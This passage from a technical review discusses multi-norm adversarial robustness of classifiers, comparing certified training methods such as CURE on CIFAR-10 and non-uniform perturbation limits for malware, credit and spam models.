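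Testing in one norm still overstates a model's robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and found that their accuracy in the worst norm was on average 23.5 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy. Training on several norms does not guarantee robustness in each one. In a comparison of 30 defences, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks one network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ near the top for ℓ1 but only 15th for ℓ∞.

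### Proofs in several norms

Testing with attacks can overstate robustness, as the masked gradients on MNIST showed, so proofs are especially useful here. Jiang and colleagues built their certified method, CURE, on SABR, which uses small boxes around adversarial examples. For the ℓ2 criterion, CURE searches for the adversarial example within a slightly reduced ℓ2 region.

The simplest versions of CURE combine the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ losses by adding them with equal weights, taking the larger one, or using each on half the images. The full version takes the larger loss and adds a term that makes the bounds for the two norms similar on images proven robust in one of the norms. It also mixes in ordinary training, as RAMP does. A faster version fine-tunes a network that has already had certified ℓ∞ training.

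In the table, each accuracy apart from the clean one is the share of CIFAR-10 images with a proof:

| Certified training | Clean | ℓ∞ (8/255) | ℓ2 (0.5) | ℓ1 (1) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Sum of the losses | 51.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
| Larger loss | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
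| Half of the images each | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 34.6% | 24.0% |
| CURE, full version | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE, fine-tuned | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

Most of the accuracy loss comes from the ℓ∞ criterion. Adding the ℓ2 criterion to the ℓ∞ network with the full version of CURE costs 2.3 points of clean accuracy and 2.1 points of ℓ∞ accuracy, and it raises union accuracy from 3.5 to 26.3 per cent. Going the other way, from the ℓ2 network to the same combined network, costs 29 points of clean accuracy. (The zero for the ℓ2 network counts missing proofs, not successful attacks.)

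Fine-tuning gives the highest union accuracy but lowers clean accuracy to 40.2 per cent, nearly 12 points below that of the network it started from. The abstract misleadingly describes this result as CURE improving union robustness "to" 25.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, but 25.8 points is the increase, from 3.5 to 29.3 per cent. Its figures for MNIST and TinyImageNet (32.0 and 10.6) are also increases. The TinyImageNet increase comes from the simple version, which uses each loss on half of the images and did slightly better than the full version.

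### Limits that differ by input feature

The ℓp norms treat all input values alike, which makes little sense for a credit application or a computer program. An attacker can pad a malicious file with extra bytes, but may not be able to remove the permissions it needs to do harm. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual limit with

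‖Ωδ‖_p ≤ ε,

where δ is the change to the input and Ω is a matrix. If Ω is diagonal, each feature has its own limit of ε divided by its weight. With weights of 1 and 4 and ε = 2, an attacker can change the first feature alone by 2 or the second alone by 0.5. Such a criterion need not be nested with a uniform one either. A uniform radius of 1 allows a change of 1 to the second feature but not a change of 2 to the first.

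A full matrix can also account for correlations. Erdemir and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the features. Suppose two features of a credit application, such as age and number of dependents, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of only 1.03, because the features usually rise together. Raising one and lowering the other by 1 gives a distance of 4.47, so a limit of 2 rules out that change.

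Erdemir and colleagues tested several choices of Ω on malware, credit risk and spam. Some allow larger changes to the features that matter most for the classification, and another allows changes only to the features that experts know an attacker can reach. For Windows malware, they used EMBER, a public collection of program features, and attacked real files by adding bytes that leave the program's core function intact. When the average size of change in training was about the same, all the non-uniform limits protected better than the uniform one. Limits based on expert knowledge worked best overall, as expected, because the experts already knew which three groups of features these attacks alter. Limits based on correlations among benign programs came closest at nearly every size of change and didn't require that knowledge.

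### Varying the norm and the class pair together

Loosening some entries in a table of radii never makes the table harder to satisfy, but adding a norm can make the criteria impossible to meet together, as Tramèr and Boneh's theorem shows. Wang and colleagues also raised clean accuracy by loosening some radii, whereas adding a norm usually lowers it.

Union accuracy would be just as useful for class-dependent criteria, because Wang and colleagues report verified errors separately, which does not show how many images met both radii. The certified results above also suggest caution about their equal weighting of the two losses. When Jiang and colleagues added two losses with equal weights, the result favoured the ℓ2 criterion, which was proved for 34.0 per cent of images, compared with 23.9 per cent for ℓ∞. E-AT trains more often on whichever norm's criterion is failing, and the same rule could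 help here if applied to mistakes between and within class groups.

An engineer can combine both kinds of variation by giving each pair of classes a radius in each norm, ε_p(i, j), and requiring

f_i(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every class j ≠ i, every norm p and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε_p(i, j).

The shortcut of checking only the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms still works for a linear classifier, because the margin between any two classes is also linear. If no perturbation within 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 12 in ℓ1 can change a cat image's label to "truck", then none within about 0.61 in ℓ2 can either. For "dog", with limits of 2/255 and 3, the ℓ2 radius is about 0.15.

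The multi-norm experiments of Tramèr and Boneh, Maini and colleagues, Croce and Hein, and both Jiang papers use the same radii for every pair of classes. Erdemir and colleagues come closer to the combined criterion because they vary the perturbation limits by feature and, during training, attack only examples of malicious programs, bad credit risks and spammers. But each of their tasks has only two classes, so the experiments cannot show how a network would divide its robustness between a similar wrong class and a dissimilar one.
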